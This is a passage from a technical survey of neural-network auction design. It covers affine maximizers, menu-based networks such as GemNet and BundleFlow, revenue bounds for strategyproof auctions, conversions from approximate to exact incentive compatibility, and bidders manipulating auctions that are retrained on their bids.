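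AMenuNet, which Zhijian Duan and colleagues published in 2023, uses a transformer to generate the weights, boosts and allocations from public information about the bidders and items. One trained network can therefore produce auctions for different participants. As Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues point out in *MIRT* (2026), the designer still has to fix the length of the list in advance.

### What affine maximizers cannot express

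The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every strategyproof mechanism is an affine maximizer if participants can attach any value to any outcome, including outcomes that only affect others. Bidders in ordinary auctions care only about the items they receive, and an extra item never harms them. Roberts's theorem does not apply under these restrictions, so other strategyproof auctions are possible and one of them may earn more.

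The limitation appears even with a single item. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while bidder 2's tends to be higher, with distribution function $F(t) = t^2$ on the same interval. Their priority levels in Myerson's optimal auction are $2v_1 - 1$ and $1.5v_2 - 0.5/v_2$, so the boundary between the profiles where bidder 1 wins and those where bidder 2 wins is curved. A deterministic affine maximizer compares $w_1v_1 + \lambda_1$ with $w_2v_2 + \lambda_2$, so its boundary is always straight, and no choice of weights and boosts can reproduce the optimal auction.

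The loss can be much larger when the bidders' values are correlated. Sun and colleagues consider two bidders whose values always add up to 1, each uniform between 0 and 1. A seller who sees a bid of 0.3 knows that the other bidder's value is 0.7 and can charge that amount. The optimal auction earns 0.75 on average this way, while a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 earns 0.5. In the optimal auction, a higher bid from one bidder lowers the price for the other, but in an affine maximizer for one item it can't lower that price. Sun and colleagues also construct distributions for which the best deterministic affine maximizer earns an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. Adding lotteries narrows the gap but can't close it.

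Their remedy is an extra charge that depends only on the other bidders' bids. In the example, the seller could run a second-price auction and add 0.4 to the winner's price of 0.3. The bidder can't change the charge by lying, so the auction remains strategyproof. But if the bidder's value is 0.6, contrary to what the seller assumed, a truthful bid gains it 0.3 in the second-price auction and leaves it with a loss of 0.1 after the extra charge. The new auction therefore no longer guarantees individual rationality. Training penalises such losses, and an optional correction after training rules them out.

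### Separate menus for several bidders

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) returned to the idea of a separate menu for each bidder. For each bidder, one network generates the bundles and another generates their prices, and both receive only the other bidders' bids. A menu has 300 entries, or 1,000 if there are more than five items, and always includes the option to get nothing and pay nothing. By the taxation principle, large enough networks could approximate any strategyproof auction, including those that affine maximizers can't express. With two bidders, two items and values between 0 and 1, GemNet sells a bidder one item at some profiles where AMenuNet sells that bidder nothing, even when AMenuNet can use 2,048 allocations.

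The remaining problem is menu compatibility, because the bidders' best choices may together hand out an item more than once. Training discourages this with a penalty. If $\bar\alpha_{ij}(v)$ is the probability with which bidder $i$'s choice gives it item $j$, the program minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{revenue} + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_v \sum_{j} \max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{i} \bar\alpha_{ij}(v) - (1 - s_f)\Big\}$$

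where $s_f$ is a small safety margin. If two bidders both choose an item outright, the total is 2 and the penalty is slightly more than $\lambda$. The program raises $\lambda$ as training proceeds. Like RegretNet's penalty on regret, this one leaves some violations, and Wang and colleagues accept networks with a violation rate of up to 0.1% or 0.5%, depending on the auction. Overselling is much easier to detect than regret, though, since it is enough to add up the bidders' choices.

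Lying would become profitable again if the seller fixed the remaining cases by scaling back, so that two bidders who choose the same item each get half of it, or a 50% chance of it, at half the price. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 0.5 and can buy it for 0.3. Bidder 2 values it at 0.6, and its price equals bidder 1's bid. If bidder 1 bids truthfully, bidder 2 also wants to buy, each gets half, and bidder 1 gains 0.1. If bidder 1 bids 0.7 instead, bidder 2's price rises to 0.7 and it drops out. Bidder 1 then gets the whole item for 0.3 and gains 0.2. The lie doesn't change bidder 1's own menu, but it changes bidder 2's menu and choice, which determine how much bidder 1 is scaled back.

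GemNet instead changes prices before the auction opens. Suppose bidder 1 values two items at 0.7 and 0.8, and its menu offers both for 0.9 or the second alone for 0.6. Bidder 1 prefers the pair because it would gain 0.6 from the pair and only 0.2 from the second item alone. If bidder 2 is going to take the first item, raising the price of the pair by slightly more than 0.4 makes bidder 1 choose the second item alone.

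The difficulty is that the new price has to work for every value bidder 1 might report. Its menu can't depend on its own bid, but bidder 2's choice does. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the possible values into a grid and solve a mixed-integer program for each grid point of the rival's bids. These bids fix bidder 1's menu. For each possible value $v_\ell$ of bidder 1 on the grid, the program works out what bidder 2 would choose and which of bidder 1's entries are compatible with that choice. It then looks for the smallest price changes $\Delta\beta$ for which the utility $U_\ell$ of the best compatible entry satisfies

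$$U_\ell \ \ge\ v_\ell \cdot \alpha^{(k')} - \beta^{(k')} - \Delta\beta^{(k')} + s_m \quad \text{for every } \ell \text{ and every incompatible entry } k'$$

The number $s_m$ is a second safety margin, measured in money. Whole-number variables mark which compatible entry is best at each value. A solution always exists, because the program can raise every entry's price until the bidder prefers to buy nothing. Changing one bidder's prices is enough when there are two bidders, but with more, the program adjusts one bidder at a time, taking the earlier changes into account. In the finished auction, each bidder faces the network's prices for the actual rival bids, plus the changes computed for the nearest grid point.

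This would be impractically slow without shortcuts. The table shows what each shortcut saved with two bidders, two items and a 100×100 grid for each bidder. The effects are cumulative.

| Shortcut added | Programs to solve | Whole-number variables per program | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
| Skip grid points where the menus are already compatible | 3,527 | 548,866 | 9,771 |
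| Keep most of the choices the trained menus produce | 3,527 | 38,312 | 629 |
| Only allow price rises, and ignore entries nobody would buy | 3,527 | 373 | 2.9 |
| Use a coarser grid where the menus change slowly | 3,527 | 28 | 1.1 |

The programs would take about three years to run one after another without the shortcuts, and about an hour with them. The shortcuts save this much time only if the trained networks are almost compatible already, which is why Wang and colleagues don't use a solver to design the menus from scratch.

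### From the grid to every possible value

Real bids usually fall between grid points. GemNet's proof covers them with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, changing every input by at most $d$ changes each output by at most $L d$.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between neighbouring grid points, so that every value lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of one. Let $L_a$ and $L_p$ be the constants of the bundle and price networks. Between a grid point and a nearby profile, a bidder's utility from an entry can change because its own values differ, because the probabilities in the entry differ, or because the price does. Wang and colleagues limit the total change to half of

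$$s_m = \varepsilon + L_a\Big(m\, v_{\max}\,\varepsilon + \frac{m\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big) + L_p\,\varepsilon$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible value for one item. If the best entry leads all others by at least $s_m$ at the grid point, its utility can fall by half of that nearby while another entry's rises by half, so it still can't fall behind. No bidder changes its choice.

The probabilities within the chosen entries can still shift by at most $L_a\varepsilon/2$ for each bidder. The margin $s_f = n\,L_a\,\varepsilon/2$ covers all $n$ shifts together, so no item is oversold. Since each bidder's menu doesn't depend on its own bid and every bidder gets its best entry, the auction is strategyproof for all values, including those off the grid.

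### Does the proof cover the auctions in the experiments?

A mistake in the margins would not by itself give bidders a reason to lie, because each would still get the best entry from a menu it can't influence. But the seller might sell the same item twice. It would then have to cancel or share a sale, and bidders could gain by influencing how it does so.

One condition in the proof is too strong to be useful. The best entry has to lead every other entry by $s_m$ at every grid point, even if the others are compatible too. Suppose there is a single item with a price of 0.505, and the grid has steps of 0.01. A bidder with a value of 0.51 prefers to buy and one with a value of 0.50 prefers not to, each by only 0.005. Both leads are too small, because $s_m$ includes $\varepsilon$ and is therefore at least 0.01. Changing the price increases one lead and reduces the other. Only a negative price,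 or one above the whole range of values, satisfies the condition at every grid point.

The same happens with more items. The lead of one entry over another changes by at most $\varepsilon$ between neighbouring grid points that differ in one value, but switching between the entries would require a change of at least $2s_m$. Under the full condition, a bidder would therefore make the same choice whatever its values.

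The auctions in the experiments avoid this because, where the program keeps a choice from the trained menus, it requires only that the chosen entry be at least as good as the others, with no margin. This shortcut makes useful auctions possible, but the proof as written doesn't cover them. A weaker condition may be enough, since a bidder can safely switch between entries near a grid point if each is compatible with everything the other bidders might choose there. Proving that would require a different argument, because the published one depends on nobody switching.

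A smaller error concerns bidders with additive values. If a bidder's values for two items both rise by $\varepsilon/2$, the value of the bundle rises by $\varepsilon$, but the proof assumes it rises by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Multiplying the first term of $s_m$ by the number of items corrects this. The published formula is right for unit-demand bidders, who want at most one item, because the probabilities in each of their entries sum to at most 1.

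The Lipschitz constants also have to be true upper limits. To keep them small, Wang and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch an input. They report that $L_a$ is often between 0.00001 and 0.0001 but don't explain how they bounded it. At 0.0001, a rival's bids could move anywhere from 0 to 1 without changing any probability by more than 0.0001, so competition would affect a bidder almost entirely through prices. The simplest bound that follows from spectral normalisation is thousands of times larger. If the reported figures were measured at sampled points, the true constants could be higher, since a sample can miss the steepest places.

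A solver could in principle check the finished auction directly by searching for a profile where the menus oversell. This is practical for single-item networks with 40 hidden units, but each of GemNet's networks has two hidden layers of 1,024 units.

These doubts concern the guarantee more than the auctions' quality. Theory has solved only one case with several bidders and several items, in which values take just two levels. GemNet's revenue in that case matched the optimum almost exactly. With two levels, the grid can contain every possible value, so the margins aren't needed. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) puts GemNet's revenue within 1.8% of a proved upper limit.

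GemNet was tested on auctions with up to eight bidders or ten items. The auctions with eight bidders had two items and two possible values for each, and the one with ten items had two unit-demand bidders. The largest auction with additive values from a continuous range had three bidders and five items. The grid is the main obstacle to larger auctions, because the number of programs grows exponentially with the number of rivals and items.

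### Bundles of up to 150 items

GemNet assumes that bidders are additive or want only one item. In a combinatorial auction, items can be worth more together than separately, as neighbouring radio licences often are, so a menu entry has to specify bundles, not just probabilities for individual items. If an entry offers each of three items with a probability of 0.5, the buyer might get items 1 and 2 together half the time and item 3 otherwise, or each item independently. A buyer who needs items 1 and 2 as a pair would value these two lotteries very differently. Listing a probability for every bundle avoids the ambiguity, but 50 items make about $10^{15}$ bundles.

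Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2025), in *BundleFlow*, solve this problem for a single bidder. Each entry is a lottery over a small number of bundles, and training determines which ones. The method borrows from image generators that gradually turn random noise into a picture. An entry stores a few starting points, each a list of $m$ numbers, and a differential equation moves them:

$$\frac{ds_t}{dt} = \varphi(t, s_t)$$

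At the end, an item is in the bundle if its number is at least 0.5. The program first trains the function $\varphi$ so that starting points end up close to valid bundles, where every number is 0 or 1. It then fixes $\varphi$ and adjusts each entry's starting points, their weights and the price to increase revenue. Gradient descent can therefore replace one bundle with another without listing all the bundles.

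The small number of bundles also matters for strategyproofness, because it lets the auction calculate exactly what each entry is worth to the bidder and choose the true maximum. If the auction only estimated that value, for example by drawing random bundles, it might pick the wrong entry for a truthful report. Wang and colleagues tested auctions with 10 to 150 items. Revenue fell by as much as 53% when they allowed only one bundle per entry instead of two, so the lotteries are important to the design.

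With several bidders, the bidders' choices would again have to be compatible. BundleFlow's menus could depend on the other bidders' bids and use GemNet's penalty during training, but GemNet's price changes need a grid of possible values. An additive bidder with ten items reports ten values, while a bidder with arbitrary combinatorial preferences may need to report 1,023. Even two levels per value would give a grid of $2^{1023}$ points. Wang and colleagues call reducing this complexity the crucial remaining step towards a general strategyproof auction for several bidders.

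### Exact designs for special settings

Compatibility is not a problem if the seller can make as many copies of an item as bidders want, as with software or films. *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to replace the list of entries with a price function. Its network, TEDI, assigns a price to every combination of probabilities, and each participant gets the combination that is best for them at those prices.

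A menu can become very long even when the best prices are simple. Suppose one buyer values each of ten items at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Charging 1 for each item is optimal and earns 5 on average, but a menu needs 1,024 entries to offer every bundle. In this example, TEDI earned 98% of the optimum and a menu network based on MenuNet earned 81%.

TEDI's guarantee depends on finding the participant's best combination among infinitely many. Ma and colleagues build the network so that its price function is always convex, meaning it curves upward or stays straight. The participant's utility then has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. The search must still be precise, because any remaining numerical error could in principle make a slightly different report profitable.

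The largest tests had three participants and 30 goods, and ten participants and ten goods. In the ten-participant test, a version of RegretNet adapted to the same setting had a measured regret of 0.78, whereas TEDI's is zero by design. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used directly when each good can be sold only once.

Online platforms have a different problem, because the value of an advertisement depends on what surrounds it. In an example from Elahi and colleagues, an advertisement for outdoor equipment attracts more clicks just below a friend's hiking post. If a higher bid moves it to the top of the feed, away from that post, the advertiser may get fewer clicks and have a reason to bid less. Elahi and colleagues tested earlier networks that arrange feeds and found that misreporting could sometimes increase an advertiser's utility by more than 10%.

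Checking every possible feed isn't feasible, because there are about 20 trillion ways to choose two of ten advertisements and eight of 20 posts and put them in order. MIRT's transformer therefore generates a limited set of feeds, using information about the content and the user but not the bids. Once the bids arrive, the auction picks the feed in that set with the highest total value to advertisers and the platform, and charges Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments calculated over the same set. Advertisers can't gain by lying, for the same reason as in an affine maximizer.

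The transformer generates a set of feeds without access to the bids. In training, the program draws eight random sets of bids and rewards the transformer for the value of the best feed under each, so a good set of feeds includes ones that suit different bids. So far, Elahi and colleagues have tested the method only in simulated environments, and it is designed to maximize total value, not revenue.

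*DiffAuction* (2026) uses a learned affine maximizer to divide the exposure in a generated image among several advertisers. The list of possible divisions is public, and each advertiser's expected exposure from a division is an average over past scenes. The proof that advertisers can't gain by lying takes these estimates as given. An advertiser that could predict its exposure in a particular image more accurately might still gain by lying. MIRT has the same weakness if its predicted click rates are wrong.

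Other recent designs are not exact in their final step. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) describes a network that first assigns fractions of bundles to several bidders with combinatorial values. A separate procedure then turns these fractions into a definite allocation and sets the prices. The test for profitable lies covers only the fractional stage, and the paper warns that the test results don't automatically carry over to the final outcome.

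## How much revenue does exact strategyproofness give up?

The revenue forecast for an approximately strategyproof auction assumes that bidders bid truthfully, even though they may be able to gain a little by lying. If they do lie, the seller can lose far more than the bidders gain.

*Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can be worked through with 100 equally likely kinds of buyer. Of these, 99 want only a basic product, which they value at 1. The last kind values a premium product at 10 and the basic one at 1.01. The seller asks buyers which kind they are, then sells them the basic product for 1 or the premium one for 10, so forecast revenue averages 1.09 if everyone answers truthfully. But the premium buyer gains 0.01 by claiming to want only the basic product, and the seller then receives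 1 instead of 10. Average regret is only 0.0001, but the lie lowers average revenue by 0.09, 900 times as much.

Exact strategyproofness still gives up little revenue here. If the seller lowers the premium price to 9.99, lying is no longer profitable and revenue is 1.0899. The forecast was badly wrong about the original auction's revenue but close to what an exactly strategyproof auction could earn. Measuring the revenue lost to exact strategyproofness therefore requires comparing the forecasts with the revenue of exactly strategyproof auctions.

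### The published revenues side by side

Wang and colleagues compared GemNet, which gives each bidder a separate menu, with AMenuNet, which learns an affine maximizer, and with whichever of two approximately strategyproof networks, RegretNet and RegretFormer, did better. "Uniform" and "Beta" values both lie between 0 and 1, but low values are more likely under "Beta". "Irregular" values lie between 0 and 3 three quarters of the time and between 3 and 8 otherwise.

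| Bidders × items, values | Myerson's auction per item | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet or RegretFormer | Measured regret of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, uniform | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2×5, uniform | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
| 3×3, uniform | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3×5, uniform | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |
| 2×10, uniform, unit-demand | – | 1.291 | 1.429 | 1.432 | 0.0049 |
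| 2×2, beta | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.0042 |
| 2×5, beta | 1.281 | 1.510 | 1.560 | 1.513 | 0.0106 |
| 3×2, beta | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.0032 |
| 3×1, irregular | 2.368 | 2.337 | 2.346 | 2.531 | 0.0078 |
| 3×2, irregular | 4.736 | 4.928 | 5.020 | 5.306 | 0.0108 |

GemNet earned 0.05% to 7.3% less than the approximate networks in eight of the ten settings. It earned 0.4% to 11.5% more than AMenuNet in all of them, so some of the revenue that affine maximizers lose is due to the limits of that family rather than to strategyproofness.

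GemNet matches RegretNet's original revenue of 0.878 in the 2×2 uniform auction, so a strategyproof auction can apparently earn that much. RegretNet's result alone couldn't show this, because its revenue might have depended on undetected lies.

GemNet's revenue of 3.124 with three bidders and five items needs an independent check. A seller with ten items could hold two such auctions and earn 6.25, which is more than any of the learned auctions for three bidders and ten items earned. The highest revenue among those was RegretFormer's 6.18.

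The single-item row is the most informative because Myerson's auction is the optimal strategyproof auction there. The approximate network earned 0.163 more than this optimum, about seven times the three bidders' total measured regret. It earned 0.185 more than GemNet, which fell 0.9% short of the optimum, so most of the difference is revenue that no strategyproof auction could earn.

The optimal revenue is also known from theory for Yao's auctions, where two items each have only two possible values. The approximate networks exceeded it in six of the seven cases that Wang and colleagues tried. With two bidders and possible values of 3 and 7, for instance, they earned 12.805, while the optimum was 12.740. GemNet earned 12.708 before its price changes and 12.740 after them. The changes raised revenue in all seven cases, so repairing a learned auction doesn't always reduce the seller's revenue.

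### An upper limit for every strategyproof auction

For auctions whose optimum is unknown, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, June 2026) compute a substitute, an upper bound on the revenue of any strategyproof and individually rational auction.

Their method starts from a grid of possible values. Strategyproofness then becomes a set of constraints, each requiring that a bidder with values $v_i$ not gain by reporting $v_i'$ when the others report $v_{-i}$. For each constraint, the program multiplies the bidder's loss from that lie by a multiplier $\lambda_i^{v_{-i}}(v_i, v_i') \ge 0$ and adds the result to the seller's revenue. In a strategyproof auction these losses are never negative, so the additions can't lower the total.

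The program can now drop the constraints and look for the allocation and payments with the highest total. Every strategyproof auction is still a candidate, and its total is at least as high as its revenue. The highest total is therefore an upper limit on strategyproof revenue, even if the multipliers are poorly chosen.

There is one complication. Without constraints the payments can be as large as one likes, and the total becomes infinite unless each payment's effects cancel out. They cancel exactly when

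$$\sum_{v_i'} \lambda_i^{v_{-i}}(v_i, v_i') \;=\; f(v) + \sum_{v_i'} \lambda_i^{v_{-i}}(v_i', v_i)$$

where $f(v)$ is the probability of the profile, and the sum on the left includes staying out of the auction as one of the possible "lies". This condition is called flow conservation. One can picture each set of values as a junction in a network of pipes. It takes in its own probability plus whatever flows in from values that might imitate it, and it must pass all of this on to the values it might imitate, or out of the network.

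With the payments gone, only the allocation matters. Bidder $i$'s claim on item $j$ becomes a virtual value, a relative of Myerson's priority level:

$$\Phi_{ij}(v) = v_{ij} - \frac{1}{f(v)} \sum_{v_i'} \lambda_i^{v_{-i}}(v_i', v_i)\,(v_{ij}' - v_{ij})$$

The best allocation gives each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if that value is positive, so the limit is the average of $\sum_j \max\{0, \max_i \Phi_{ij}(v)\}$.

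Suppose a single buyer values one item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A price of 1 always earns 1, a price of 2 earns 2 half the time, and no strategyproof auction earns more than 1 on average. If no flow runs from value 2 to value 1, the virtual values are 2 and 1, and the limit on revenue is 1.5, which is valid but higher than the optimum. If the high value's whole probability of 0.5 flows to the low value, the low virtual value is $1 - \frac{0.5}{0.5}(2-1) = 0$, and the limit is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which equals the optimum.

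Finding the best multipliers is hard because there are so many. With two bidders, two items and 50 levels per value, each bidder has 2,500 possible reports and more than 15 billion combinations of true values, lie and rival report. Linear programming became intractable above 10 levels. Jiang, Parkes and Wang instead train a neural network that takes the rivals' values and outputs how the flow leaving each junction is divided. A small share always leaves the flow network altogether. Solving a system of linear equations then gives flows that satisfy conservation whatever the neural network's weights are, so the resulting limit is valid even if poor training makes it loose.

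The grid makes the limit too high because it rounds every value up. Lifting corrects for this when values are uniform. It spreads each flow evenly over the values that share a grid point, so that a bidder whose value is 0.003 below its grid point imitates only values that are also 0.003 below theirs. The distance between the bidder's value and the imitated value is the same as on the grid, and each virtual value falls by exactly the amount that rounding had added. Because the construction covers all values between grid points, the resulting limit applies to the continuous auction.

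With 50 levels, lifting lowers the limit for the 2×2 uniform auction from 0.908 to 0.892. The GemNet auction in this comparison earned 0.876, which is 1.8% below the lower limit. With three bidders and two items, GemNet earned 1.079, which is 3.7% below the limit of 1.120.

GemNet may be closer to the optimum than these gaps suggest. In the auction with one bidder and two items, where the optimum is known, the limit was 1.6% too high with 50 levels and 0.6% too high with 200. The 2×2 limit also fell by 0.020 when the grid went from 25 to 50 levels, more than the gap that remains between it and GemNet. The doubts about GemNet's proof don't affect the limit, so AMenuNet's 0.863 is within 3.3% of the best possible even if GemNet is set aside.

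In the same comparison, Wang and colleagues list a revenue of 0.908 for RegretNet in the 2×2 auction, but the figure is probably RegretFormer's. Ivanov and colleagues reported that revenue for RegretFormer, with the same regret of 0.00054 that Wang and colleagues list. It is 0.016, or 1.8%, above the limit, so no strategyproof auction can match it. RegretNet's own published revenues, 0.878 and 0.889, are below the limit. This difference fits the guided search by You and colleagues, which found far more regret in RegretFormer than in RegretNet. With three bidders, the revenue listed for RegretNet is 1.111, just below the limit of 1.120, so the limit can't show whether some of that revenue depends on regret.

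When values aren't uniform, lifting doesn't directly give a limit on revenue. Jiang, Parkes and Wang prove that the grid's limit plus a correction is valid for the continuous auction, and that the correction disappears as the grid becomes finer. The correction is large on practical grids, and they leave it out of their results for beta values. Those results, 0.588 for two bidders and 0.760 for three, are therefore limits only for the auction on the grid. The approximate networks' revenues, 0.578 and 0.734, are below these limits, but we can't conclude anything about the continuous auctions from that.

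### Converting an approximate auction into an exact one

If a seller could make any approximately strategyproof auction exactly strategyproof with little loss of revenue, small regret would hardly matter. With one buyer, the seller can do this by offering a discounted menu, the construction behind the formula that Rahme and colleagues use.

With several bidders, letting each choose its favourite outcome changes the auction that the others face, because choosing an outcome amounts to choosing a report and so alters the mix of reports. Daskalakis and Weinberg (2012), in *Symmetries and optimal multi-dimensional mechanism design*, solved this problem for auctions that are ε-BIC, meaning that no bidder can gain more than ε on average by lying if the others are truthful. Their technique makes the auction exactly BIC and reduces revenue by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

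The technique finds each bidder a better report and submits it on the bidder's behalf. For each bidder, the program draws "surrogates" and "replicas" from the distribution of that bidder's values, and adds the bidder's actual report to the replicas. It then calculates how much each replica would gain on average if a given surrogate's values were entered in the original auction in its place, with all prices reduced by a fraction $\eta$, and pairs replicas with surrogates to maximize the total gain. The bidder pays a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves price for the surrogate paired with its actual report, and the program enters that surrogate's values in the original auction.

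A bidder has no reason to lie in the pairing, because its price reflects only the loss its choice causes the replicas. On average, the other bidders are unaffected, because the surrogate that represents a bidder has the same distribution as the bidder's true values. As in the one-buyer menu, the discount keeps bidders from switching to cheap outcomes.

With $n$ bidders and revenue $R$, the conversion loses at most $\eta R$ plus a constant times $n\varepsilon/\eta$. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ makes both parts proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The RegretNet that earned 0.889 in the 2×2 auction had an average regret of 0.00055. If we generously assume that no bidder could gain more than this on average, whatever its values, and that the constant is 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.068, so the converted auction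 is guaranteed only 0.821. Selling each item separately by Myerson's method earns 0.833 without any conversion.

The result also limits how much extra revenue an auction can earn by being only approximately BIC. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) applies it to a single item, where no exactly BIC auction can earn more than Myerson's. An ε-BIC auction can therefore earn at most on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ more than Myerson's. When ε is 0.0001, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.01, a hundred times as large, so the bound allows an auction's excess revenue to be many times its regret.

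The conversion is also hard to compute. The gains in the pairing are averages over all the other bidders' possible values, and computing them exactly takes exponential time. Estimating them from samples introduces errors that can make lying profitable again. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by using random samples to make choices with exactly the right probabilities, without knowing the averages. If bidders can always opt out, the revenue loss is on the order of $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A second version works for any set of outcomes but needs full knowledge of the distributions, and it loses on the order of $nm\varepsilon$, where $m$ is here the number of possible value lists per bidder. The running time grows only polynomially with that number, but that number grows exponentially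 with the number of items, so ten items with ten levels each give ten billion lists.

These conversions can also reduce welfare, the total value that bidders get from the outcome, for example when a bidder ends up without a partner in the pairing. Conitzer and colleagues designed a conversion that never reduces welfare. For each bidder, it draws an arrow from one value list to another whenever a bidder with the first list would like the outcome meant for the second at least as much as their own. If the arrows form a loop, the lists on it can swap outcomes without making anyone worse off. Once the loops are gone, the method picks a list that still has a profitable lie and lowers its price, along with the price of every list with arrows leading to it, by the same amount. It repeats this step until no lie is profitable.

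The revenue loss is at most the regret, ε, times the total number of value lists across all bidders. With a regret of 0.00055 and two bidders who each have ten possible values for each of two items, the seller could lose up to 0.11. With 100 possible values per item, the limit rises to 11, far more than the auction earns. For a single buyer whose value lists are equally likely, the number of different outcomes on offer can replace the number of lists, which lowers the limit if the menu is short.

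No conversion that preserves welfare can do much better in general. Suppose a product has 100 versions and there are 100 equally likely kinds of buyer, numbered so that buyer 1 values version 1 at 1 cent, buyer 2 values version 2 at 2 cents, and so on. Each buyer except the first also values the version just below its own, at 0.01 cents less. If the seller charges every buyer its full value, revenue averages 50.5 cents per buyer, but each buyer except the first can gain 0.99 cents by posing as the one below. Removing this incentive while every buyer keeps its own version requires each price to exceed the one below by at most 0.01 cents. The top price is then at most 1.99 cents, and average revenue falls to about 1.5 cents.

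If the seller instead lets buyers choose from the old price list, nearly all of them take the version below their own, and revenue is still 49.5 cents. Total value falls by less than 0.01 cents per buyer, so almost all of the lost revenue comes from refusing to give up this small amount of welfare. In the example as Conitzer and colleagues printed it, buyers value the two versions equally, so the seller could use the old price list without losing any welfare. The example here repairs their argument by giving buyers a small preference for their own version.

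The conversion applies to RegretNet only if each bidder has finitely many possible value lists, all equally likely. This is because RegretNet limits only average regret, which can be low even if a rare kind of bidder would gain a great deal by lying. Removing that gain may require lower prices for every bidder further up the chain.

All of these methods produce auctions that are BIC, not strategyproof. Requiring strategyproofness can reduce revenue by an amount that doesn't shrink with ε. Conitzer and colleagues use an example from Yao in which two bidders value each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A BIC auction can earn 3.1875 there, while the best strategyproof auction earns 3.125. No conversion from ε-BIC to strategyproof can close this 2% gap.

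RegretNet's training penalises lies that a bidder could tell after seeing the others' bids, so the example doesn't rule out converting small expected ex post regret into full strategyproofness with little loss of revenue. Conitzer and colleagues left open whether this is possible, and Wang and colleagues still knew of no such conversion in 2024. Surrogates don't provide one, because replacing a bidder's report with a surrogate's leaves the other bidders' prospects unchanged only on average. A bidder who knows the actual reports could still find a profitable lie.

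## Do the guarantees survive when an auction is retrained on its bidders' data?

The guarantees described so far cover a single auction and assume that the seller knows the value distribution. A seller usually has to estimate it from past bids, so returning bidders can influence the next auction by lying in this one.

Suppose a seller offers a buyer one item in each of ten rounds at a price of 0.7, and each item is worth 0.8 to the buyer. A buyer who always accepts earns 0.1 per round, or 1.0 in total. If a single refusal leads the seller to cut the price to 0.3 for the other nine rounds, the buyer earns $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$ instead, and the seller's revenue falls from 7.0 to 2.7. Ex post regret is zero in every round because the buyer can't change the price it currently faces, so a search for profitable lies within a round would miss this manipulation.

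### Patient and impatient buyers

In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied this problem because many auctions on advertising exchanges have only one bidder, so the reserve price determines the revenue. In their model, the seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer chooses the strategy that earns it the most over all rounds. An impatient buyer values later gains less than immediate ones.

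One of their algorithms starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal. For 10,000 rounds, they recommend a cut of about 1%. If the item is always worth 0.8 to the buyer and each round of delay makes a gain worth 10% less to it, the buyer starts to accept at about 0.73, and the seller earns about 7,250 of a possible 8,000. A buyer who doesn't discount the future keeps refusing for about 480 rounds, until the price is below 0.01, and the seller earns about 80 in total.

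A better algorithm can't solve this, because Amin and colleagues prove that the seller's loss must grow with the buyer's patience. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives a lower bound on the loss of one twelfth of the buyer's "horizon", the sum of the weights the buyer attaches to all the rounds. For some value distributions, a seller facing a perfectly patient buyer therefore loses at least 1/12 per round on average, however long it keeps learning. The impatient buyer in the example has a horizon of only 10 rounds, so the lower bound on the total loss is less than 1.

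Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient in practice, since an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release. But the horizon is measured in rounds. An advertiser who discounts the future by 10% per day and takes part in 1,000 auctions a day has a horizon of about 10,000 rounds, which leaves plenty of time to profit from a lower price.

### Shading the training data

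A bidder can influence Myerson's auction in the same way if the seller calculates the priority levels from past bids. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both bid truthfully, each gains 0.083 on average and the seller earns 0.417. If one bidder instead always bids a hundredth of its value, the seller concludes that this bidder's values lie between 0 and 0.01 and sets it a reserve price of 0.005. The bidder then wins when its value is above 0.5 and its rival's is below about 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time, and usually pays 0.005. Its average gain more than doubles to about 0.186, and the seller's revenue falls to about 0.25.

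*Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues, 2019) showed that a bidder can find such a strategy without knowing how the seller's algorithm works. The bidder multiplies its values by randomly varied factors, lets the seller train an auction on the resulting bids, and shifts towards the factors that earned it more. The other bidders stay truthful. Against MyersonNet, a learned single-item auction that is exactly strategyproof in each round, the bidder raised its average gain from 0.083 to 0.169, and revenue fell from 0.417 to 0.304.

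They also tested the strategy against RegretNet with two items.

| Bidders, values | Bidder's gain, truthful | Bidder's gain, strategic | Revenue, truthful | Revenue, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, uniform | 0.149 | 0.306 | 0.882 | 0.696 |
| 3, uniform | 0.096 | 0.148 | 1.034 | 0.985 |
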